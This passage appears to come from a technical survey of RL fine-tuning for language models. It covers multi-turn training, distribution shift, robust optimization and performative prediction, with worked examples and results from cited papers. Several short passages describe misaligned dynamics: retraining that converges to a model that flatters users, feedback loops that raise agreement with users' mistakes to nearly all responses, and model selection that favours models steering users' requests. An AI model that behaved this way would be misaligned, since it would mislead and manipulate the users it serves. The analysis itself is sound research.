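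where ε is the average squared error of the fit. C_y is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response, and C_s is the corresponding ratio for reaching a transcript. If the comparison policy always asks and the current one asks 1% of the time, both ratios are at least 100. Coverage of responses is therefore no longer enough, because the model also has to reach the conversations in which good later responses are possible. The theorem starts from a uniformly random policy. Over all possible texts, that makes C_y astronomically large, so the bound explains the method better than it predicts a training run.

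The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with those of the 8B model before this training on 500 test prompts. The table gives the average win rate over the five turns for methods that use the same kind of regression.

| Source of the earlier turns | Training on the last turn only | Training on every turn |
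|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current model | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Fixing either problem adds about 2.7 points, and fixing both adds about 5. With 500 prompts, the standard error at any single turn is about 2.2 points, but two other families of algorithms also improved after either fix. REFUEL's 8B model beat the 70B model by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 at turn five, although the 70B model had the higher average, 61.2%.

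Gao and colleagues also ran a version where the user's questions were fixed in advance, so the model's earlier answers couldn't affect them. On the same set of prompts, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while training on every turn with dataset histories won only 34.4%. The mismatch in histories can therefore matter even when the user doesn't react to the model's answers.

### Preferences between whole conversations

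In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) learn directly from comparisons of two complete conversations. They argue that a rater can't judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user replies and what the assistant does next.

Their formulation is a contextual MDP with H turns, where the context might be the initial prompt. It has a preference function instead of a reward. This function gives the probability that a rater prefers one final state to another under the same context. In a conversation, the final state is the full transcript.

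Without a reward, the goal is a policy that raters prefer, on average, to any alternative. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two copies of the model compete for the rater's preference. Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO) estimates how each response affects the chance that the finished conversation will be preferred to one generated by the current policy. It raises the probability of responses that improve this chance, while a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy. Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium if the policy can set its probabilities separately in every state.

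They tested it on Education Dialogue, where a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as discussion or lectures, and the teacher doesn't know which. The single-turn baseline learned from comparisons of individual responses, judged by their likely effect on the conversation. The table gives win rates over 1,000 conversations for two model sizes. MTPO-τ is a variant that plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies.

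| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Gemini Ultra was the judge and had also supplied the training preferences, so these results show how well each method learned one language model's preferences about teaching. In a second baseline, the judge compared the two responses after each was continued to the end of the conversation. Multi-turn RLHF still won 59.2% of the time against this baseline, according to a smaller judge model. Lang and colleagues suggest this is partly because the continuations came from the old policy and became misleading as the policy changed.

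Comparing whole conversations can favour the wrong policy in the rice example. A correct guess scores 1, and a correct answer after a question scores 0.9. A rater who always picks the higher-scoring conversation picks the guess whenever it is right, and also when both conversations fail, because the guess took less time. Such raters therefore prefer guessing in 55% of pairs, even though asking scores 0.3 more on average. If raters ignored the penalty for asking and chose at random when both conversations succeeded or both failed, they would favour asking 70% of the time. As with the Borda count, comparisons lose information about how much better one outcome is.

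### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well 15 already trained models perform when a user reveals a task gradually. They split 600 instructions for six kinds of task into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Average performance was 39% lower than with the full instruction in one message. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. On database queries, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the pieces in one message and 46.0 with the pieces spread over several turns.

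On most tasks the models had an advantage in the longer conversations, because the simulation stopped as soon as any attempt was correct. They still did worse, mainly because they became less consistent. The score in a model's better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had enough information and then relied too much on those answers.

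Repeating the instructions recovered only part of the loss. When every user message restated all earlier pieces of the instructions, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 90.9 when a single message contained all the pieces. The final user message contained the same information as that single message, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the earlier turns, including the model's own wrong answers.

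A one-turn reward would encourage answering too early, but the study didn't compare training methods, so it can't show that single-turn training caused the early answers. The newest models in the test date from the first half of 2025, so current models may do better. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) offers some evidence that training can help. It used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems split across turns, and reports better results on Laban and Hayashi's tasks, including code and summarization.

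### Tool use and turn limits

Programs and tools can take the user's place in a multi-turn task. *RLEF* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write code and revise it after seeing test results. A model trained on single attempts solved 10.9% of the test problems. Adding a second model, trained separately to repair the first one's output, raised this to 12.6%, but a single model trained on whole sequences of attempts reached 16.0%. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) combines tool calls with a simulated user and assigns credit to each turn separately. In one example, training halved the number of turns a task took, to 28.

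*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of training depends on how many turns the model has. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four interactive tasks, including a programming task that allowed up to ten turns. The table gives the model's Pass@8 on the programming task as a percentage.

| Turn limit, as a share of the maximum | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
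|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.0 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Trained with the full limit | 29.2 | 48.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| Trained with varying limits | 38.1 | 54.3 | 60.5 | 61.2 |

Standard training rewards a solution on the last turn as much as one on the first, so it does little to favor shorter solutions. In contextual MDP terms, the turn limit is part of the context, and standard training uses only one value. The method in the last row draws a new limit for each group of attempts and states it in the prompt. It added 7.5 points over standard training at the tightest limit, averaged over the four tasks, three algorithms and both model sizes.

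Zhu and colleagues also compared the single actions a model chose before and after standard training in identical situations. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in the programming task and 42.8% in a grid-navigation puzzle. These figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7% right after a mistake was deliberately inserted. They conclude that training mainly improves recovery from errors.

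The grid scores assume perfect play after the action being scored. Neither model plays perfectly, so an action with a lower score could still be the better choice for that model, just as asking about the rice is a bad idea for a model that can't use the reply. The results after inserted mistakes don't depend on this assumption alone, because the trained model also went on to finish the task more often (in the puzzle, for example, 51.3% of the time compared with 38.6%).

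### Goals the model can't see

A contextual MDP with a visible context is sufficient if the context and the current state contain everything that affects the reward and the probabilities of what happens next. The navigation puzzle meets this condition if the model can see the whole map. The question about rice doesn't, because the right answer depends on whether the user is planning a main course or a side dish, which the model can't see.

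Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the policy receives observations that don't fully determine the state. The transcript is the observation, and the user's goal g is the hidden part of the state. The policy can still infer something about the goal, and the expected final reward for a transcript s is

Σ_g P(g|s) · r(s, g)

Averaging over goals in this way turns the problem back into an MDP whose state is the whole transcript. Gao and colleagues' formulation can therefore handle hidden goals, as long as the policy keeps the full transcript. A summary that leaves out "it's a side dish" would not be enough. Similarly, the teacher in Education Dialogue can learn the student's preference only from the student's replies.

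The conversion also fixes how common each goal is. If 90% of users want a main course, guessing 750 g is worth 0.9 and the model should not ask. A model trained with a simulated user who wants each dish equally often would ask these people too many questions. (Effects that last beyond the conversation, such as a user who stops asking for help, need a larger model of the environment, which a later section covers.)

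### Uncertainty left by limited training

Even if the prompt determines the right answer, a model may not have learned enough to find it. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show that this kind of ignorance also makes a problem partially observable. They start from a probability distribution over the MDPs consistent with the training contexts. In their epistemic POMDP, each episode takes place in a single MDP drawn from this distribution, and the policy can't observe which one. If the distribution correctly describes the uncertainty after training, a policy's expected reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time.

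Ghosh and colleagues' main example is image classification with repeated guesses. The policy sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1 and the policy tries again with the same picture, while a correct guess ends the episode. The picture determines the label, so the optimal policy for the training pictures always gives the right label immediately. Ghosh and colleagues trained a policy with a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until the episode ended after 20 guesses.

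Suppose that, for a new picture, the labels "shirt", "coat" and "dress" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Strategy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8 with a limit of 20 guesses, infinite without one |
| Choose each time at random, in proportion to the probabilities | 2 |
| Choose each time at random, in proportion to their square roots | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order and never repeat one | 0.5 |

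The last strategy is optimal, and the square-root rule is the best for a policy without access to its earlier guesses. On training pictures where the policy assigns probability 1 to the correct label, all four strategies are right on the first guess, so they earn the same training reward. Adding randomness everywhere doesn't solve this in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the policy is about each picture.

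The problem disappears if the policy has one guess and receives no feedback. The expected reward is then

Σ_y p(y) · (π(y) − 1)

where p(y) is the probability that y is the right label. This is linear in π, so the best policy puts all its probability on "shirt", which is also what an ordinary classifier would choose. Uncertainty still causes mistakes, but no action can reduce it in time to help. The same is true of the contextual bandit, where the KL-regularized optimum needs only the average reward of each response over everything the model considers possible.

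With more than one turn, the best action can be one that would be wrong if the facts were known. If the user were known to want a main course, the model should say 750 g, and if a side dish, 500 g. Asking is best only because the user's choice is unknown. Training on a short, fixed list of prompts can therefore teach the model not to ask, even though it would still need to on new prompts. Once the model has memorized which dish each training prompt refers to, answering immediately earns a reward of 1, while asking earns at most 0.9.

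As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues train several policies on overlapping samples of the training contexts, penalize disagreement between them and combine the results. With four policies, this method beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. They did not test language models.

### Repeated wrong answers in language models

Language models can get stuck in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with one response per problem, then gave it five attempts at each test problem. The only feedback after a wrong answer was a request to try again. In about 70% of the cases where the model failed all five times, it gave the same answer each time. A model that ignored the feedback and put 93% of its probability on one wrong answer would give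 that answer on all five attempts about 70% of the time.

They then trained the model on episodes of up to five attempts with the same minimal feedback. Five-attempt success on held-out mathematics problems rose to 88.5%, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. Five-attempt success on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was 75.2% before training, 66.8% after single-turn training on mathematics and 85.2% after multi-turn training. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed without repeating an answer would always succeed within four attempts. Much of the improvement on MMLU may therefore come from elimination. Liu and colleagues also report improvements on the first attempt, which elimination can't explain.

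*Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on experiments with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The multi-turn training of Liu and colleagues also helped little on GSM8K, raising the same model's success rate from 93.0% to 95.3%, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

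## Deployment prompts that differ from the training sample

The guarantees for new prompts assume that training and deployment prompts are independent draws from one distribution D. This can fail even if the model has no influence on what people ask. Developers choose training prompts that are useful for learning, so these were never a sample of real use. Users and their topics change over time. Prompts also arrive in groups that share a user, an application or a system prompt, so they aren't independent. (The next section covers models that change their own future prompts.)

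### How much reward a shift can cost

Suppose a fixed policy earns an average reward f(x) on prompt x, always between 0 and 1. If the prompt distribution changes from D to D′, its expected reward changes by

Σ_x (D′(x) − D(x)) · f(x)

The total variation distance, TV(D, D′), is half the sum of |D′(x) − D(x)| over all prompts. It equals the total probability gained by the prompts that became more common, which is also the total lost by the rest. Since f lies between 0 and 1, expected reward changes by at most TV(D, D′).

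Suppose 10% of traffic now comes from a new kind of application, and the rest still follows D. The distance is 0.1, so the policy's score can fall by at most 0.1. It falls by the full 0.1 only if the policy is always right on the old prompts and always wrong on the new ones. A policy that scores 0.85 on the old prompts drops to 0.765 at worst. Training on more prompts from D would reduce sampling error but not this possible loss. The bound assumes that the reward function stays the same, and it leaves out the KL penalty, which has no upper limit.

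The bound is often useless when applied to exact text. If an operator adds today's date to the system prompt, every prompt is new and the distance is 1, although almost nothing important has changed. Sorting prompts into categories gives smaller distances, but we must then assume that the policy's average reward within each category stays the same in deployment. If these averages differ by at most 0.2 between categories, a distance of 0.35 lowers the policy's overall average reward by at most 0.07.

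### Filtering prompts by difficulty

When all the responses to a prompt score the same, their rewards give GRPO no learning signal, so developers often remove such prompts before training. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a typical filter. Before reinforcement learning, the developers sampled 16 responses per question from the model and kept the questions with 1 to 15 correct responses. They filtered the remaining data again during training, using newer checkpoints.

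A question with success probability p passes this filter with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. The table applies the formula to an invented mix of user requests.

| Success probability | Share of real use | Chance of passing the filter | Share of training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 30% | almost 100% | 74% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 15% | 4% |

The distance between the mix of training prompts and the mix of real requests is 0.44. The same model would succeed on 59% of the training prompts and 74.5% of real requests, so its training reward is a poor estimate of its performance in use.

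Other developers use different thresholds. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports keeping problems that the model solved at least once but no more than 80% of the time, with a stricter limit of 40% for instructions. Combinatorics made up half of the mathematics data, so the developers also resampled the data to give four fields equal shares. *P1-VL* (2026), on physics olympiad problems, starts with problems whose pass rates are below 0.7 and lowers that limit during training. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) cites findings that training is most efficient on prompts the current policy solves about half the time. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), the selection method often skipped routine calculations as too easy and kept moderately difficult problems.

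These filters make sense for learning, but they make D depend on the model, so two models trained from the same dataset can end up with different prompt distributions. Also, if later training damages the model's performance on solved prompts that were removed, the training data contain no failures that would correct it.

The exact filter's effect on accuracy is less clear. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares two similar definitions of difficulty. One removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other removed 27.6%. Across five training runs with each, held-out accuracy differed by less than one point. The experiment was too small to detect differences of that size, so it doesn't show that the filters are equivalent.

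### How real use changes

WildChat is a public dataset of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their transcripts. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Writing tasks made up over half of the conversations in some months, including 53.7% in November 2023. Self-expression, which includes small talk, role play and personal reflection, was generally below 10% through most of 2023 and 2024, then rose to 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. That increase alone implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the distribution of conversations in June 2025 and the distribution in any month when self-expression was below 10%.

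The size of the increase is uncertain. The sample averages about 1,350 conversations a month, and the shares count conversations rather than users, so a few very active people could account for much of the change. A language model assigned the topics, and Ma and colleagues did not check these labels by hand. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that a related label, "expressive", was correct for only 35% of the conversations its classifier assigned it to.

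Different sources of real prompts also disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues compared their sample with OpenAI's global usage data:

| What the user wants | WildChat, Australia | OpenAI, global |
|---|---|---|
| A task done, such as writing or coding | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| To express something | 11.3% | 18.1% |

The distance between these two mixes is 0.35. Part of it may reflect how Australians use chatbots, and part may come from how WildChat recruits its users. Ma and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as controlled. Still, a developer who used these conversations as a sample of real use could be training on prompts very different from those that OpenAI's users send.

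The mix of prompts a chatbot receives can shift as its user base changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports growth across age groups and countries, and a rising share of users with typically feminine names. Existing users' prompts can also change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked the same participants and found that they asked about a steadily wider range of topics, including health and mental health. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) likewise reports that people use ChatGPT for more kinds of tasks over time.

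### Ten thousand prompts from fifty applications

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts, 200 from each of 50 applications. Prompts from one application share a system prompt and often a subject, so the model tends to do well on all of them or badly on all of them. Let σ² be the total variance of the scores and v the share of it that lies between applications. The variance of the average score is then

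vσ²/50 + (1 − v)σ²/10,000 = (σ²/10,000) · (1 + 199v)

Dividing 10,000 by the last factor gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

| Share of variance between applications | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,344 |
| 0.1 | 478 |
| 1 | 50 |

If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for independent prompts and 1.8 points when v is 0.1. Collecting more prompts from the same applications helps very little, because at v = 0.1 even an unlimited number would give only the precision of 500 independent prompts.

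Without knowing v, a developer can still get a guarantee by treating each application as a single draw. With unlimited responses per prompt, the held-out bound from the section on new prompts is an error of 1.4 points for 10,000 independent prompts and 19 points for 50 independent applications. The wider bound matters when the developer wants to predict performance on new applications. If the model will serve only the same 50 applications in the same proportions, the differences between them no longer add sampling error.

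Usage studies have the same problem when some users contribute many conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* handles it with a bootstrap clustered by user, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole users, keeping each person's conversations together.

### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization trains a policy for the worst prompt distribution within a chosen set. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use all distributions within a total variation distance ρ of the training distribution D. Their policy objective is

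max_π min_{D′: TV(D′, D) ≤ ρ} E_{x∼D′} [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

They fit the reward model similarly, by minimizing its worst-case loss on the preference data, and also give a robust version of DPO.

Robust training would change nothing if the policy could set its probabilities separately on every prompt and the reward were correct, because the KL-regularized optimum doesn't depend on the prompt distribution. It matters when improving responses to some prompts makes responses to others worse, or when the reward model is more accurate on some prompts than on others.

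Suppose 90% of prompts are about cooking and 10% about medicine. Policy A scores 0.95 on cooking and 0.5 on medicine, while policy B scores 0.88 and 0.8. A has the higher average on the training mix, 0.905 compared with 0.872. With ρ = 0.2, the share of medical prompts could rise to 30%, where A scores 0.815 and B scores 0.856. Robust training therefore selects B, which scores 0.033 lower on the training mix but 0.041 higher in the worst case.

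In practice, Mandal and colleagues reweight the examples in each batch. The worst allowed weighting shifts a total weight of ρ from the examples with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a batch of ten with ρ = 0.2, the two examples with the lowest loss get no weight, and the weight of the example with the highest loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With ρ = 1, the example with the highest loss gets all the weight.

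They trained reward models from Gemma-2B on 400,000 preference examples and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The table gives scores for two of the benchmark's four categories and the overall average, in percent.

| Radius ρ | Difficult chat | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 45.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
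| 0.1 | 44.3 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

A small radius improved performance on reasoning but somewhat lowered it on difficult chat, and the average barely changed. At the largest radius, the reward model performed no better than guessing.

Robust DPO's accuracy on the training distribution, by contrast, rose from 60.9% to 64.5% at ρ = 1, the radius that ruined the reward model. On the two other datasets, the best scores came at intermediate radii. Trading average performance for protection against shifts should not raise accuracy on the training distribution, so some of the improvement probably comes from training harder on difficult examples, which can help even without a shift.

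### Other sets, other kinds of robustness

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to RLVR. Its first method groups prompts by how often the current model solves them within eight attempts, then gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. On Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised Pass@8 by 9–13% relative to GRPO. A second method kept the weights equal but sampled more responses for some groups and fewer for others, and gained about as much. The loss is GRPO's own objective with its sign reversed, plus the KL penalty. Because GRPO's advantages cancel within each set of responses, the GRPO part of the loss starts at zero for easy and hard prompts alike. The loss therefore doesn't directly measure difficulty, and the gains are weak evidence that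 the method protects the hardest group.

Users' preferences can also change even if the prompts stay the same. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) tests ordinary and robust versions of DPO under such shifts. One robust version uses an uncertainty set based on KL divergence and weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more weight on hard examples. In a small experiment, they trained models on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse, while the robust versions stayed stable.

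On public benchmarks, with Llama-3.1-8B and τ = 0.01, the KL version scored 75% on instruction following and 22% on mathematics, while DPO scored 62% and 3%. The KL version did worse than DPO on multistep reasoning puzzles, scoring 36% compared with 44%. DPO's very low mathematics score may mean that ordinary DPO training damaged the model and that the robust KL version avoided some of the damage.

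Robustness can also require more data. In Xu and colleagues' bounds, halving the error in the policy's parameters takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves faster rates that match ordinary RLHF in favourable cases, including for Xu and colleagues' methods, so at least part of the extra data requirement came from the earlier proof.

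In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) reweight segments within responses. They trained Llama3-8B on mathematics problems and compared two robust versions of their method with a version that does not reweight. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Method | English | Spanish | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reweighting | 73.2 | 66.0 | 7.2 |
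| KL version | 77.3 | 67.6 | 9.7 |
| Chi-squared version | 78.7 | 66.8 | 11.9 |

Both robust versions did better in both languages, but their advantage shrank in the move to Spanish, so the benefit was again larger close to the training data. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on the same set of school problems, the robust versions had average accuracies of 79.8% and 80.1%, slightly below the 80.2% without reweighting. Training the robust versions took 16–17% longer. Each result comes from a single run.

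### When the hardest examples are wrong

Robust training can put too much weight on mistakes in the data. Suppose 1% of examples have the wrong label and a loss of 4, while the others have a loss of 0.5. With weights proportional to exp(loss), the mislabelled examples get 25% of the total weight. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training classifiers to estimate how closely each response resembles human-preferred ones, then multiplying the example's loss by a factor based on these estimates. A high loss therefore counts for less if the response looks unreliable. With DPO on a dialogue dataset, this raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama and from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral, with uncertainties of one to two points.

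Difficulty filtering deals with the same risk by removing the hardest prompts. *P1-VL* notes that a problem the model never solves may be very hard or badly written. A robust objective could give such a problem the most weight, while many RLVR pipelines would discard it before training.

### Shifts outside the chosen set

A robust guarantee covers only the distributions in the uncertainty set, and a larger set can make the model worse. Mandal and colleagues' reward model did best at a radius of 0.2 and much worse at 0.4. The distance between the WildChat sample and OpenAI's data is 0.35 when we sort conversations into only three categories, and the distance between the full prompt distributions is at least as large.

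The radius is also a poor guide to new kinds of prompt. A new application with 10% of traffic changes the distribution by only 0.1, but reweighting old prompts can't reproduce what its users ask. If the training data contain the rice question but no question about flour, no reweighted batch will contain one either. A set based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples have to move, can include new prompts that resemble old ones, but it needs a measure of similarity under which nearby prompts need similar answers. The questions about the amount of rice and its boiling time are close by most measures of text similarity, but they need different methods.

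## Deployed models that change the prompts they are later trained on

A deployed model can change the prompts it is later trained on, whereas the shifts in the previous section would have happened whatever the model did. For example, if an assistant tells someone to cook 3 kg of rice for ten people, that person's next question may be about leftovers. A developer who trains on logged conversations will then train on a question that the model caused.

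*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed data distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the paper's example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The same notation can describe fine-tuning on users' prompts and feedback.

### Stable models and optimal models

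Write ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces: θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_PS)} ℓ(z; θ). Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when we judge every candidate on the data it would itself produce: θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ).

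Take a cooking assistant whose users want either a recipe (type A) or an explanation of a technique (type B). The model can't tell which, so it gives weight w to recipes in every answer. If a share q of requests are of type A, the average loss is

q(1 − w)² + (1 − q)w²

For a fixed q, the best choice is w = q. But users who see more recipes also ask for more of them, so that q = 0.3 + 0.5w. A developer who starts at w = 0.3 and retrains after every deployment gets the following results:

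| Round | Weight w | Share of type A after deployment | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.563 | 0.248 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.240 |

The stable point is w = q = 0.6. Substituting the formula for q into the loss accounts for the model's influence on its users and gives 0.3 − 0.1w. This is lowest at w = 1, where 80% of requests are for recipes and the loss is 0.2. If q had stayed at 0.6, moving to w = 1 would have raised the loss from 0.24 to 0.4, so the loss falls only because the model shifts users towards recipes. At w = 1, the loss for users who still want a technique is 1, compared with 0.36 at the stable point.

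Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this optimum. From w = 1 it moves to 0.8, then 0.7, and back towards 0.6, because each round treats the current requests as fixed. A developer who tried several versions and kept the one with the lowest loss after users had adjusted would be selecting for models that steer users' requests.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), compares this search to a bandit problem in which each action is a whole model. Finding the optimum usually requires exploring how the world responds to many models, while data from one deployment are enough to check stability. The survey calls the optimum typically more desirable because its loss is lower. In the cooking example, lower loss doesn't imply a more desirable model, because the loss function ignores whether users wanted to be steered.

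### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three constants (ε, β and γ in their notation):

- The sensitivity s limits how much the data change with the model. The Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most s times the distance between θ and θ′.
- The smoothness L limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the model or the data.
- The strong convexity m is the minimum upward curvature of the loss.

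Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sL/m, so repeated retraining converges geometrically to a unique stable point if s < m/L.

In the cooking example, let z be 1 for type A and 0 for type B. The loss is then (z − w)², which gives L = m = 2, and the formula for q gives s = 0.5. The factor is 0.5, which matches the table, where the gap to 0.6 halves each round.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose users ask for whatever the last model neglected, so that q = 1 − w. Then the sensitivity is 1, and retraining from w = 0.3 makes w alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

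They also show that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2L_z·s/m apart, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Here L_z is 1 and the bound is 0.5, close to the actual distance of 0.4. Both are large on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a stable point is near an optimum.

It is unrealistic to assume that a language model's loss is strongly convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the data distribution as a function of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits fine-tuning better, because users respond to a model's answers, not to its weights.

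### Changed prompts and changed feedback

A deployed model can change both which prompts users send and the score a given response to a given prompt receives. D(θ) combines these two effects because it covers both inputs and outcomes, but fine-tuning theory should keep them separate.

If only the frequencies of prompts change, the KL-regularized optimum for each prompt stays the same. A policy that can set its responses freely on each prompt is then stable after one round of exact training. The frequencies matter in the cooking example because the model uses the same w for every request. If each request stated its type, the model could use w = 1 for recipes and w = 0 for techniques, with no loss at any q.

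Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the same point about retraining language models to predict text. Changing how often contexts appear does not change the optimum, as long as every relevant context still appears. If users give up on a type of question, its prompts can disappear from the data, and nothing then corrects the model's answers to it.

Changed feedback is a more serious problem because it alters the target. Hardt studies outcomes of the form a·f* + b·h, where h is the deployed model's prediction and f* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Plain retraining converges if b is between −1 and 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, it converges to f*, and the error shrinks by 10% per round. If the feedback is stronger, retraining needs regularization to converge, which keeps the direction of the signal but changes its scale.

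However, a stable signal can still be a bad one. If users reliably reward flattery, whichever model is deployed, retraining will converge to a model that flatters them.

Hardt also considers models trained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If each round uses 10% new real text and 90% text from the latest model, the model's error falls to a tenth of its initial value after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier data and adds new text in the same proportions, the error falls roughly as t^−0.1, so each tenfold reduction requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 10 billion. These results assume unlimited data and exact fitting, and they apply to imitation, not reinforcement learning.

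A KL penalty can limit the feedback loop in reinforcement learning. Suppose a reference model agrees with users' mistakes 20% of the time. Users get used to agreement, so they score it above correction by 0.2 + 0.5a, where a is the deployed model's current rate of agreement. Each training round reaches the exact KL-regularized optimum for the latest scores.

| Training | Rate of agreement after round 1 | Later rate |
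|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, fixed reference | 31% | settles at 34% |
| β = 0.1, fixed reference | 83% | settles above 99% |
| β = 0.5, reference reset every round | 31% | 96% after round 5 |

With two kinds of response and a fixed reference, one round multiplies small differences in a by at most k/(4β), where k is the feedback strength (0.5 here). Any β above k/4 therefore guarantees a single stable point. Resetting the reference, which helped preserve coverage in an earlier section, removes this guarantee.

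### Outside drift and inherited errors

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines the two sources of change by drawing a share α of the data from an outside distribution P_t and the rest from D(θ). The factor in the convergence theorem becomes (1 − α)sL/m, so a larger outside share makes retraining more stable, but the stable point now moves with P_t.

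Suppose half of the cooking requests come from outside, and 30% of those are for recipes. The stable weight is then 0.4. If the outside share of recipe requests jumps to 70%, the stable weight rises to 0.67, and one round of retraining moves the model's weight to 0.6. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss grows at most in proportion to the total distance the stable point moves. Retraining works well when the jumps are occasional but can lag behind constant change.

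Sampling errors also carry over from one round to the next. In Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, the error of a retrained model has two parts: the noise in the latest sample, and the effect of earlier errors on the distribution that supplied it. With n requests per round, the cooking assistant's variance near the stable point follows

new variance = 0.24/n + 0.5² · old variance

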